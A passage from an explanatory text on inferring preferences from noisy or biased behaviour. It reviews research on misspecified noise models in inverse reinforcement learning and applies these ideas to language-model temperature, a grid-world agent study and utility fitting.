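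*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning what to do. It first assumes only that the agent has *no regret*, which roughly means that its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. Under this assumption, an observer can generally infer only which action the agent prefers in each state, because the agent's behaviour need not reveal how it ranks the others. If the agent instead chooses by softmax, the error in the inferred rewards has a limit that depends on how often the agent visits each state. But to follow the softmax rule exactly, the agent would have to know the value of every action, which is an unlikely assumption for an agent that is still learning.

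## How far a wrong noise model distorts the inferred values

No formula describes exactly how people choose, so every noise model is wrong to some extent. Some errors are nearly harmless, such as assuming softmax when Ana's choices follow the probit rule. Others ruin the inference, such as not knowing that she overrates noodles. Theorems about which errors matter are mostly discouraging, while experiments are mostly encouraging, largely because researchers make different assumptions in each about what the observer already knows.

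### Errors that leave the best choice intact

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define when an observer can be wrong about an agent's planner and still infer a reward close enough to the true one. The agent has true reward R* and planner g, so the observer sees the policy g(R*). She believes the planner is f, and with unlimited data she infers some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). Her model is *robust* to this error if every such R′ is close enough to R*. The definition also requires that f can produce every policy that g produces, and that the inferred rewards are close enough to the true one when the planner is in fact f.

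Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether R′ is close enough to R*. The weaker one requires them to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and changing the rewards for an action's possible outcomes without changing their average.

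By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to any agent that gives every action a nonzero probability and whose most likely actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. By the stricter standard, it is robust only to a wrong value of β. The same is true of the entropy-regularised model. The model of a perfectly optimal agent is not robust to any error by either standard.

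Confusing the two softmax models can lead an observer to infer the wrong preference. In the earlier example, the restaurant has one dish worth 2 and the canteen has five dishes worth 1 each. If Ana follows the entropy-regularised policy, she picks the canteen 63 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational policy will conclude that the canteen is better and send her there every day, so her lunch will be worth 1 instead of 2.

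Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced these all-or-nothing standards with a distance. To calculate it, take all the rewards that differ from R only by potential shaping or by moving reward between an action's possible results, and pick the one whose squares have the smallest sum. Then divide it by its length, the square root of that sum, and call the result s(R). The distance between two rewards is

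d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It also limits how much true reward someone can lose by switching to a policy because R′ favours it. Measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, this loss is at most a constant times the distance.

For a single choice, we compute s(R) by subtracting the average value and rescaling. The table applies the formula to Ana's lunches, with an observer who always assumes softmax with β = 1. Values are listed in the order noodles, sandwich, nothing.

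| How Ana chooses | Her true values | What the observer infers | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with β = 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 4, 2, 0 | 0 |
| Probit | 2, 1, 0 | 2.07, 1.15, 0 | 0.03 |
| ε-greedy with ε = 1/3 | 2, 1, 0 | 1.39, 0, 0 | 0.26 |
| Softmax with β = 1, but she overrates noodles by 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.71 |
| Softmax with β = −1 | −2, −1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 1 |

The observer recommends the right lunch as long as Ana's errors are random and noodles remain her most common choice, but goes wrong when the errors are systematic. When Ana overrates noodles, the true and inferred values are at right angles, meaning they are unrelated. The formula gives a distance of 0.71 between such rewards, although Skalse and Abate give about 0.5.

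### Small errors about patience or the environment

The observer also has to assume a discount factor γ and a model of what each action leads to. Skalse and Abate prove that if her γ differs even slightly from the agent's, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible. This holds for every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including all three standard ones, provided that actions affect what happens next. A distance of 0.5 is very large, since an observer who ignored the data and assumed that the agent was indifferent between all policies would be at most 0.5 from the truth.

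Ana's lunch shows how this can happen. The walk to the noodle bar is worth −0.7 and the noodles are worth 3, so with γ = 0.9 the trip is worth 2. Suppose an observer has worked out this total from Ana's choices but believes that γ is 0.89. If the observer assumes the noodles are worth x, she will infer that the walk is worth 2 − 0.89x. The observer can't find out x, because all Ana ever does at the noodle bar is eat.

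One reward that fits gives 180 for the walk and −200 for the noodles. With γ = 0.89 the trip is worth 180 − 178 = 2, as it should be, but with Ana's real γ it is worth 180 − 180 = 0, less than the value of a sandwich. If the observer later learned Ana's real γ and planned with this reward, she would give the wrong advice. If she kept using 0.89, the errors in the reward and in γ would cancel, and her advice would be right until something else changed.

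An error about the environment can do the same. Skalse and Abate give an example of an agent on a slippery grid, where trying to step right moves it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for any move to the right. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right. Trying to step right earns 1 on average under both, so the agent behaves the same way under either. If the grid were not slippery and every step went where the agent intended, it would want to step right under the first reward and avoid it under the second. An observer who wrongly believes the grid is not slippery can therefore infer the opposite of the truth.

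Small errors in the observed policy can also matter. If Ana's only options are noodles and a sandwich, and β is 1, she picks noodles 50.5 per cent of the time when they are better by 0.02 and 49.5 per cent of the time when the sandwich is better by 0.02. The two policies are almost identical, but the distance between the two rewards is 1, the maximum. Ruling out small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a reward can contain large numbers that come from potential shaping, like Ben's deposit at the café, and still make one action only slightly better than another.

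These are worst-case results, since one pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting which rewards are possible might recover the guarantees, as long as the true reward isn't excluded. For example, if only one step in the environment can carry reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best.

### When the error stays in proportion

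Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether an observer who improves her behavioural model can expect to infer rewards more accurately. They describe the reward by a list of parameters, θ, and measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred θ. They measure the behavioural model's error by the *KL divergence*, the average of ln(true probability / assumed probability) over the actions the agent takes.

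Hong and colleagues also give a discouraging worst case for actions that come from a continuous range, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any record of actions, they construct an agent that is as close to the observer's model as we like and for which the recorded actions are the most likely ones, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The agent greatly overrates a tiny interval around each recorded action. These intervals are so narrow that they barely affect the policy as a whole, but they contain all the observer's data. An agent's biases are unlikely to match an observer's data in this way, and Hong and colleagues don't expect it to happen in practice.

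Under an extra condition, they prove that the expected error is in proportion to the model's error:

E[‖inferred θ − true θ‖²] ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least c everywhere, for both the agent and the observer's model. Roughly, once raising a parameter has started to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where going up is best when a parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

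The guarantee also weakens as c shrinks. For a softmax choice between two options with β = 1, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over all the gaps the observer considers possible, where p is the probability of choosing the better option. 2/c is about 19 if gaps of up to 2 are possible, but about 44,000 if gaps of up to 10 are possible, which makes the guarantee practically useless.

In experiments, the error in the inferred reward grew no faster than the bound predicts. Hong and colleagues first used three small grids in which the only unknown was the reward for reaching a goal. The simulated agents either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or discounted the future too heavily. The researchers then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and the unknown was the pad's position. These agents misjudged the engines or were still learning to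 play. In every case, small errors in the model of the agent led to small errors in the inferred reward.

They also collected games from ten people, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity, and trained a program to imitate their play. As they gradually shifted the observer's model from a near-optimal player towards this imitation, the error in the inferred position fell steadily. This is encouraging, but the model was moving straight towards the policy that had produced the data, and researchers trying to improve a model of people don't know which direction that is.

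Hong and colleagues prove that an error in the discount factor γ changes the policy at most proportionally, so under their condition the error in the reward is limited too. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in γ, however small, rules out a useful guarantee. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, and their condition on curvature excludes potential shaping. In Ana's case, changing x while keeping the trip's value at 2 doesn't change the probabilities, so their logarithms can't curve in that direction and c would have to be 0.

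Skalse and Abate object that most real problems don't have a unique best-fitting reward. The experiments could not test this objection, because each had only one unknown number, with a limited range of possible values. If the observer knew that any meal's value to Ana was between −10 and 10, an error of 0.01 in γ would change the value of her trip by at most 0.1. Whether a small error in γ is harmless therefore depends on how much the observer knows about the reward before seeing any behaviour.

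### Setting β too high or too low

In theory, a wrong β is harmless because it only multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that it can do serious harm in practice. Their observer had only a few choices to learn from, and the rewards had a fixed overall size, so the observer could not compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards.

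They also found that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. Suppose Ana prefers noodles, but her first three lunches are a sandwich, noodles and another sandwich. The observer starts with equal probabilities for the two earlier hypotheses, which swap the values of noodles and a sandwich. With β = 1, the probability that Ana prefers noodles falls to 0.27. With β = 0.1 it is 0.48, so the observer has learned almost nothing. With β = 5 it is 0.007, so the observer is nearly certain that Ana prefers sandwiches, which is false. Ghosal and colleagues prove that whenever a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never errs, the true reward fits as well as any other for every assumed β, so a low β does little damage.

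This asymmetry concerns decisions based on the inferred reward. When Ghosal and colleagues compared the inferred rewards directly with the true ones, underestimating β increased the error too.

The observer can estimate β, rather than assume a value, by asking people to pursue a reward she already knows. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people moving around a grid of coloured squares, where each colour had its own reward. They estimated β from 20 demonstrations and then inferred a new reward from five. They measured success by *regret*, which is 0 if planning with the inferred reward works as well as planning with the true one, and 1 if it works no better than moving at random.

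Fitting β helped even when the simulated people were biased in ways that softmax doesn't describe. For people who were both short-sighted and too focused on the most intense moment of an experience, regret was 0.37 with β set to 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. Fitting didn't help with people who were too optimistic about where their moves would take them. The best β for them varied from one reward to another, so a β estimated on one task was a poor estimate for the next.

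The researchers then tested seven real people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The demonstrations were hard to give because the marker kept sliding unless the person pressed a key in time. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the program could choose which kind of question to ask (p = 0.0001). Each person contributed five of the 35 trials, so the trials are not independent and the p-values may make the evidence look stronger than it is.

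In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons only when β was high. A demonstration can reveal more because the person chooses from everything she could have done. But if someone chooses carelessly from a long menu, the observer will often learn little about her tastes, whereas an observer who offers two dishes can pick them so that either answer is informative. So when β is low, the observer can learn more from comparisons, even if people answer them just as carelessly.

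### What biased agents reveal

An observer who understands an agent's bias can sometimes learn more from it than from a rational agent, as with the optimist near the dangerous hole. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan tested this more widely. They generated 20 random environments, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible rewards, and simulated agents with various biases. An observer who knew each agent's exact bias watched that agent for up to 30 steps. They scored the observer by *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability she finally gave to the true reward, so lower is better.

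For every bias except distorted perception of gains and losses, some setting made the agent more informative than a rational one. With 30 steps, the most informative agents were optimists, followed by agents that misjudged how much control they had, then Boltzmann-rational agents with β = 10. This ranking compares the biases at their best settings. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

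A driving simulation shows where the extra information comes from. A driver with one of four possible rewards had to merge into traffic, so guessing would give a log loss of ln 4, about 1.39. The observer's log loss was 0.69 when the driver planned three steps ahead, 0.82 for five steps and 1.38 for seven. The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever its reward, so the observer learned almost nothing. The other two sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if their reward gave enough weight to speed.

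Wrongly assuming that a biased agent was Boltzmann-rational harmed the observer's inference much more than any difference between the biases did. The observer could do worse than if she had ignored the data and kept her prior. For example, a short-sighted agent may head for a small reward nearby because it can't see a larger one further away, and the observer will conclude that the agent doesn't value the larger one much more.

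An observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a limited number of planning steps, did better than one who ignored short-sightedness. Hong and colleagues likewise found that partial improvements to a model are worthwhile.

Shah and colleagues, by contrast, found that ignoring systematic biases often did little harm. They scored the observer by how well her plans worked, whereas log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. The choice of score also matters in the driving simulation. Another method picked a single best-fitting reward for each driver, and planning with that reward gave a normalised return of 0.94 for the most short-sighted driver and still 0.86 for the most far-sighted one, from whose behaviour the observer had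 learned almost nothing. The observer in *Human irrationality* also assumed a β of 10 when she used the wrong model. Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that a lower β would have made her less confident and her mistakes less serious.

### A different β for each comparison

Lowering β can't help if people choose the worse answer more often than the better one, because a softmax model with any positive β will then assign the worse answer the higher value. In one such question, from Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read that Linda studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most then say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

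Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose to give each comparison its own β when training language models on human feedback. A second language model estimates the probability D that the person's answer reflects a bias, and

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is the threshold at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. D depends on the answer the person chose as well as on the question, so someone who gets the Linda question right keeps a high β.

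Suppose three people out of four give the biased answer. With β = 1 for everyone, the fitted reward favours that answer by ln 3, or about 1.1. With β = 0.1 for the biased answers and β = 0.9 for the correct one, the best fit favours the correct answer by about 1.7, even though only one person gave it.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases, one of 205 questions and one of about 30,000. They simulated human feedback by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Language models trained with the variable β chose biased answers significantly less often than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The method also worked when the estimates of bias were imperfect.

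This β is better thought of as a weight that reflects how far the developers trust each answer. It no longer describes how people choose, because with the fitted gap of 1.7, the formula gives a probability of 0.82 for the correct answer and 0.46 for the biased one, which add up to more than 1. The developers need an independent way to decide which answers to trust, and Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the second model where it was systematically wrong. Probability theory supplies the label for the Linda question, but no such theory can determine whether Ana is biased when she prefers noodles.

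## Inferring values from simulated agents and language models

To test a hypothesis about what someone values, an observer has to work out what a person with those values would do. She can do this by hand for a single choice of lunch, but for a long series of choices by someone with false beliefs or bad habits, it is easier to simulate the person with a computer program. The simulated agent can represent a hypothesis about a real person. Researchers can also use it to test a method of inference, because they know what values they gave it. Language models are programs too, but nobody explicitly programmed their values, so researchers have started to infer them from the models' choices.

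### Agents written as programs

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Owain Evans and colleagues, builds simulated agents in WebPPL, a programming language with built-in commands for drawing random values and calculating probabilities. One agent, Tom, is choosing between two restaurants. A bad meal is worth −10 to him, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The chances of a bad, good and spectacular meal are 20, 60 and 20 per cent at the Italian restaurant, and 5, 90 and 5 per cent at the French one. The expected value is therefore 3.2 for the Italian restaurant and 5.3 for the French one.

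Tom's program draws a restaurant at random, with equal chances. It then simulates meals there to find the expected value, and adds β times this value to the log probability of that draw. WebPPL rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. Adding a term to the log probability multiplies the probability by the exponential of that term, so the result is the softmax rule. With β = 1, Tom chooses the French restaurant 89 per cent of the time.

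This technique is called planning as inference because the program finds an action in much the same way as it would find the cause of an observation. Weighting each restaurant by its expected value avoids the mistake of a cruder version, which would suppose that Tom has had a spectacular meal and infer where he probably ate. That version would give the Italian restaurant a probability of 80 per cent because it has more spectacular nights, even though it is worse on average.

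To infer Tom's values, the observer puts a second program around the first. The outer program draws possible values for Tom from a prior, runs Tom's program with them, and weights them by the probability of Tom's actual choice. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that a bad meal is worth −10 or 0 to Tom. Tom chooses the Italian restaurant 11 per cent of the time if it is worth −10 and 35 per cent of the time if it is worth 0. So if he goes there, the probability that he doesn't mind bad meals rises from 50 to 76 per cent. *Social cognition*, an online tutorial on WebPPL, explains that the language allows one inference inside another, which is useful for reasoning about someone who is also reasoning.

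Biases are also easy to add. In Evans and colleagues' program for hyperbolic discounters, the agent works out the value of an action by simulating its own next choice. The program uses a number called the delay, which measures how far away a choice is, to set how heavily to discount it. The programs for naïve and sophisticated agents differ only in the delay they use for the simulated choice. A naïve agent increases the delay by one, so it expects to see the choice as it does today. A sophisticated agent sets the delay to 0, because the choice will be immediate by the time it has to make it.

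The outer program has to run the agent's planning for every combination of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise that the observer considers possible. Evans and colleagues allowed a limited number of values for each and checked every combination, which is feasible for a small map with a few restaurants. In larger problems, planning time can grow exponentially. One can write almost any planner as a program, so the technique doesn't show which planner is right.

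### How people judge goals

In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009) tested whether people interpret behaviour by inverting a model of this kind. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals. The researchers described the dot as an intelligent alien, paused each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four paths by the same alien and predicted its route from a new starting point.

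Baker and colleagues compared these judgements with three models in which the alien receives a small penalty for each step and chooses its actions by softmax. In one model the alien has a fixed goal, in another its goal may change along the way, and in the third it may have a subgoal to visit first. They also tested the rule of thumb that the alien's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards. The table shows how closely each model and the rule of thumb correlated with people's average judgements.

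| Model | Goal while the alien is moving | Earlier goal, judged afterwards | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did well in the first experiment because it usually gives the same answers as the other models. It failed when the alien had walked around a wall with a gap in it. The alien's latest step fitted goals A and B equally well, but an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. People took this into account and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the rule of thumb gave them about equal probability.

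The fitted values of β show how much the apparent noise depends on the observer's other assumptions. In the first experiment, the best β was 0.5 for the model with one fixed goal, but 2 for the model with changing goals and 2.5 for the model with subgoals. The fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as an error, so it fit best with a lower β, which means a more erratic alien. In the second experiment, the best β for the model with changing goals fell from 2 to 0.5 although the aliens took the same paths, so β here partly reflects the people judging the alien. Baker and colleagues suggest that people found the task harder, or expected more noise because the instructions said that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go.

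The researchers drew the paths themselves, so nobody in these experiments chose a route by softmax or any other rule. The high correlations are good evidence about how people interpret behaviour, but they don't show that people behave as the models assume. No single model was best in all three experiments, and an observer would have to know in advance whether to look for changes of goal or subgoals.

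### Preferences that are themselves probabilities

In all of these models, an agent with less noise would do better. Tolpin and Dobkin reject this assumption and treat Alice's 55/45 split between two bars as her preference. They also explain how such preferences combine.

Suppose Alice also likes to see Bob. Tolpin and Dobkin measure this by how often she would go to the bar he was heading for if she knew his plans and otherwise liked both bars equally. Let this be 90 per cent. In fact she doesn't know his plans, but thinks he will go to the first bar with probability q. Their model then gives

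ln [P(first bar) / P(second bar)] = ln(0.55/0.45) + (2q − 1) ln(0.9/0.1)

If q is 0.55, the right-hand side is 0.20 + 0.1 × 2.20 = 0.42, so Alice goes to the first bar 60 per cent of the time.

Tolpin and Dobkin designed this model to replace one that infers Alice's choice from the assumption that she and Bob meet. In the older model, Alice also goes to the first bar 60 per cent of the time, but she does so even if she cares only about meeting Bob. They point out that she should then always go to the first bar, since Bob is more likely to be there. In their model, she does so when the 90 per cent is raised to 100.

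However, their equation is also the softmax rule with β = 1, a difference in reward of 0.20 between the bars and a reward of 2.20 for meeting Bob. Tolpin and Dobkin show this themselves and conclude that rewards are an indirect way of writing down probabilities, but one could just as well conclude the reverse. No record of Alice's choices in this example could show which conclusion is right.

The two readings differ about what counts as a mistake. Treating Alice's probabilities as her preference is plausible when she is choosing a bar, but it means that none of her choices count as mistakes. If a chess player overlooks checkmate in one game out of ten, we should not conclude that she has a 10 per cent preference for overlooking it. Tolpin and Dobkin reply that people invented the rewards in games, and that maximising a reward is rarely best. But people also make mistakes outside games, such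 as taking the wrong exit on the motorway. Asking what Alice would do if she knew Bob's plans corrects for her ignorance of those plans but not for her carelessness.

Tolpin and Dobkin tested the proposal only in simulations. In one, Bob and Alice each choose between two bars. Bob wants to meet Alice, she wants to avoid him, and each reasons about the other's reasoning. When their preferences are mild (75 per cent for Bob and 25 per cent for Alice), their choices settle down with more rounds of reasoning, but when their preferences are strong (90 and 10 per cent), their choices swing between the bars more widely with each round. To infer preferences from these choices, an observer would also need to know how many rounds of reasoning each of them had done.

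### Testing a method on simulated demonstrators

Simulations are also the most common way to test a method for inferring rewards. Suppose a researcher simulates Ana with values of 2, 1 and 0, has her choose 10,000 lunches by softmax with β = 1, and then infers her values from those choices by assuming the same rule and β. The inferred gaps between adjacent values will both be very close to 1. This would happen whether or not any real person chooses by softmax, because the researcher used the same rule to generate the choices and to infer the values.

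Such a test can still show that the program has no bugs and that there is enough data, but success doesn't show that the method works on people. A failure can be more informative. When Cao and colleagues gave a program the exact policy, it still found the wrong rewards, which showed that different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

A researcher can avoid this circularity by generating the data with a different rule from the one used for inference, as Shah and colleagues did with overconfident and short-sighted agents. But this tests only the errors she thought to simulate. She can also test predictions on real choices, as Ziebart and colleagues did with taxi drivers, but a model can predict well and still be wrong about values. To check inferred values directly, she needs data from real people whose rewards she knows.

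In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues paid 58 participants for points in a task where they moved around a small grid to reach a goal. White tiles were safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. One group did the task knowing which colours were safe. The other group had to show someone else which colours were safe, and earned a bonus if that person then did well on a different grid. The researchers gave both groups' paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm and compared the rewards it inferred with the true ones.

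The algorithm inferred the rewards more accurately from people who were showing than from people who were doing, although it assumed that everyone was just doing the task. A person who takes the shortest route reveals little about the tiles she doesn't need, whereas someone who is teaching takes detours to step on safe colours and often walks in loops. On average, people who were showing revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people who were doing.

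A softmax model with a low β could treat these loops as noise, but it fitted the teachers' behaviour less well than a model of teaching did. In that model, the teacher imagines an observer who is inferring the rewards from her path, and she favours paths that would lead the observer to the right answer:

P(path | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | path)^α

Here α sets how strongly she favours the clearest paths. This is another nested inference, since the imagined observer is also reasoning about someone who does the task by softmax.

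Ho and colleagues made the inference easier by not allowing the algorithm to give any coloured tile a positive value. Without this restriction, it could have explained a loop over purple tiles by inferring that purple was worth points. The experiment also relies on the assumption that people cared only about the points, which is more reasonable for a short paid task than for most of life.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

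A person may also behave oddly because she is still finding out what she likes. Someone new to a film service might try several genres before discovering that she prefers thrillers, and the recommender system has to infer her tastes in the meantime. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves results about what an observer can infer in such a case under two assumptions about the learner.

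The weaker assumption is that the learner has no regret in the long run. If there is only one state and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer can do well by always guessing that the learner's last action is the best one. Following these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than the learner does, because the observer copies her one step late. The observer still can't learn how strong the preferences are. A learner who always takes the same action has no regret whether only that action gives a reward or all actions give the same reward. Her behaviour is identical in both cases, so every method must be badly wrong in at least one of them.

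On the stronger assumption, the learner chooses by softmax over her current estimates of the values, and the estimates approach the truth. Her choices need not become less random, because β stays the same. The observer counts how often she has taken each action so far, takes logarithms, and divides by β. With one state, the error after t choices is, with high probability, at most about

(1/p_min) × [(2/β) √(2 ln(2AT/δ) / t) + f(t)/t]

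Here p_min is the smallest probability of any action, A is the number of actions, T is the total number of choices, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The learner's own errors up to time t total at most f(t). If f(t) grows like √t, both terms shrink towards zero, so her early mistakes gradually stop mattering.

The guarantee is very conservative. Even if Ana already knew her own values, it would take about 1.9 million lunches to bring the bound down to 0.1 with δ = 0.05, although a few thousand would usually be enough in practice. The guarantee is also weakest for careful agents. With β = 1, the factor 1/p_min is about 11 for Ana's lunches, but with β = 5 it is about 22,000, because she then almost never skips lunch.

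With several states, the observer gets a similar guarantee for Q-values, but the guarantee gives less weight to states the learner seldom visits. The paper conjectures that an observer can also learn to predict a softmax learner's eventual policy, with total error growing roughly like √T. It leaves out learners who explore heavily at first and then settle down, which would require β to rise over time. An observer who assumed a constant β for such a learner would mistake early exploration for weak preferences.

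### Temperature in language models

For a language model, unlike a person, we know that the last step of a choice follows the softmax rule. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a score for every possible next token. The software around it divides the scores by a number called the temperature, applies softmax to turn them into probabilities, and draws a token at random from those probabilities. Whoever runs the model sets the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged, and a lower one acts like a higher β.

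Suppose a model has to answer with a single token and, at temperature 1, picks noodles over a sandwich 73 per cent of the time. The logarithm of the odds is 1. At temperature 0.7 the logarithm rises to 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and the model picks noodles 81 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that β is 1 will infer that the gap in value has grown by 43 per cent, although only the temperature has changed. All gaps grow by the same factor, so this is the familiar ambiguity between β and the scale of the rewards. Anyone who knows the temperature can correct for it.

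The correction no longer works if the model reasons in writing before it answers, because the temperature also affects every token of the reasoning. Suppose the reasoning begins with one of four considerations, which determines the answer. At temperature 1, the model begins with the sandwich being quick 40 per cent of the time, and with the taste of noodles, their warmth or the pleasant walk 20 per cent of the time each. The last three all lead to noodles, so the model chooses noodles 60 per cent of the time.

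A lower temperature favours the single most likely beginning, which leads to the sandwich. At 0.7 the share of noodles falls to 53 per cent, whereas the simple correction predicts a rise to 64 per cent. At 0.5 it is 43 per cent, which reverses the apparent preference, and near 0 the model almost always chooses the sandwich. The cause resembles the problem with red and blue buses, since three separate reasons favour noodles but they add to the share of noodles only if the model sometimes draws the less likely ones.

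### A language model in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied inverse reinforcement learning to gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid of 81 squares. At each step it saw the whole map and whether it had the key, reasoned in writing, and moved up, down, left or right. The researchers recorded 200 runs with 3,194 decisions, all at temperature 0.7.

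They assumed that the model chooses a move by softmax over the values of the squares that the moves lead to. They estimated the value of a situation as a weighted sum of the model's average activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and chose the weights that best fitted the model's moves. They did this separately for the moves the model made after reasoning and for those it made when forced to answer immediately.

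In situations left out of the fitting, the inferred values predicted 29.2 per cent of the moves the model made without reasoning and 45.2 per cent of those it made after reasoning. Random guessing among four moves would give 25 per cent. Okcu and colleagues warn against comparing the two results directly, because the model strongly favoured some moves when it answered without reasoning. But neither figure suggests that this method has captured what the model is pursuing.

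The method did much better when the researchers replaced the model's moves with those of a perfect planner. In a separate test on a map with four rooms, accuracy rose from 45 to 96 per cent. The activations therefore contain enough information to rank moves sensibly, but the model's own moves don't follow that ranking closely. Part of the difference is unavoidable because a planner's moves are fixed, while the software drew the model's moves at random. If a model takes its most likely move 60 per cent of the time, no method can predict its moves with more than 60 per cent accuracy. The comparison doesn't show how much of the failure is due to randomness and how much to wrong assumptions about how values lead to moves.

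Okcu and colleagues also calculated how much value the model lost by not taking the best move, given where its activations suggested it was. They call this the *belief–action gap*. It fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 with it, although the model's position was harder to read from its activations after reasoning. They found the same pattern with several values of β, but this offers limited reassurance because changing β mostly rescales the fitted values. It also doesn't test the effect of changing the temperature, which would have produced different moves and reasoning. They fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the two gaps may not be in the same units.

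Interrupting the model gave the most useful results for interpreting the randomness. In 1,276 decisions, the researchers stopped the reasoning at many points and measured the probability of each move if the model had to answer at that point. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The most probable move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

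The strength of preference an observer infers therefore depends on when she looks. If the other three moves share the remaining probability equally, the gap between the chosen move and each of the others is about 0.5 at the start and 3.5 near the end. By the end, most of the randomness has already entered through the reasoning, and little is left in the choice of the move itself.

Okcu and colleagues confirmed that the reasoning influences the move. When they gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with that reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on the current map. They also added a sentence stating that the second most likely move was correct. If the model's original move had a probability below 0.7 at that point, the model always switched to the suggested move, and even above 0.95 it switched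 62.5 per cent of the time. A neutral sentence changed the most likely move in fewer than 10 per cent of cases.

### Which variation is uncertainty

There is little sign that the model wavers because it is unsure about the map. When the researchers asked it about its surroundings during the reasoning, its accuracy was 82.8 per cent before it settled on a move and 83.0 per cent afterwards. Of 682 changes in its favourite move, only 14 coincided with an answer about the map becoming right or wrong. In three decisions, the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting that the way was blocked, so an observer who assumed that its moves reflected its beliefs and values would have to infer that it preferred walking into walls.

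The early spread in the move probabilities is easier to understand as uncertainty about which move is best, which would explain why it shrinks as the reasoning goes on. But real uncertainty should respond to evidence, and the added sentence contained no information about the map. The model may treat a statement in its own reasoning as already established, which would make its reliance on the sentence understandable. Even so, probabilities that one unsupported sentence can overturn are a poor measure of how much the model values one move over another.

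Sampling adds randomness to a language model's answers that is separate from the model's uncertainty. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 makes the answers more varied without increasing that uncertainty. Researchers can remove this source of variation by reading the probabilities of a one-token answer directly, which they can't do with a person.

Variation between differently worded questions is harder to deal with. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, and fitted a random utility model with normal shocks. Each outcome x has an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², so that

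P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The choices of more capable models were more consistent and fitted this formula better. That is evidence that their answers have a common structure, but a good fit doesn't reveal what the variances stand for.

Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. If researchers ask every question in both orders and combine the answers, each option wins half the time, and the formula implies that all outcomes have the same average utility. The answers depend only on the order and give no information about the outcomes, but combining them makes the model seem indifferent and unsure.

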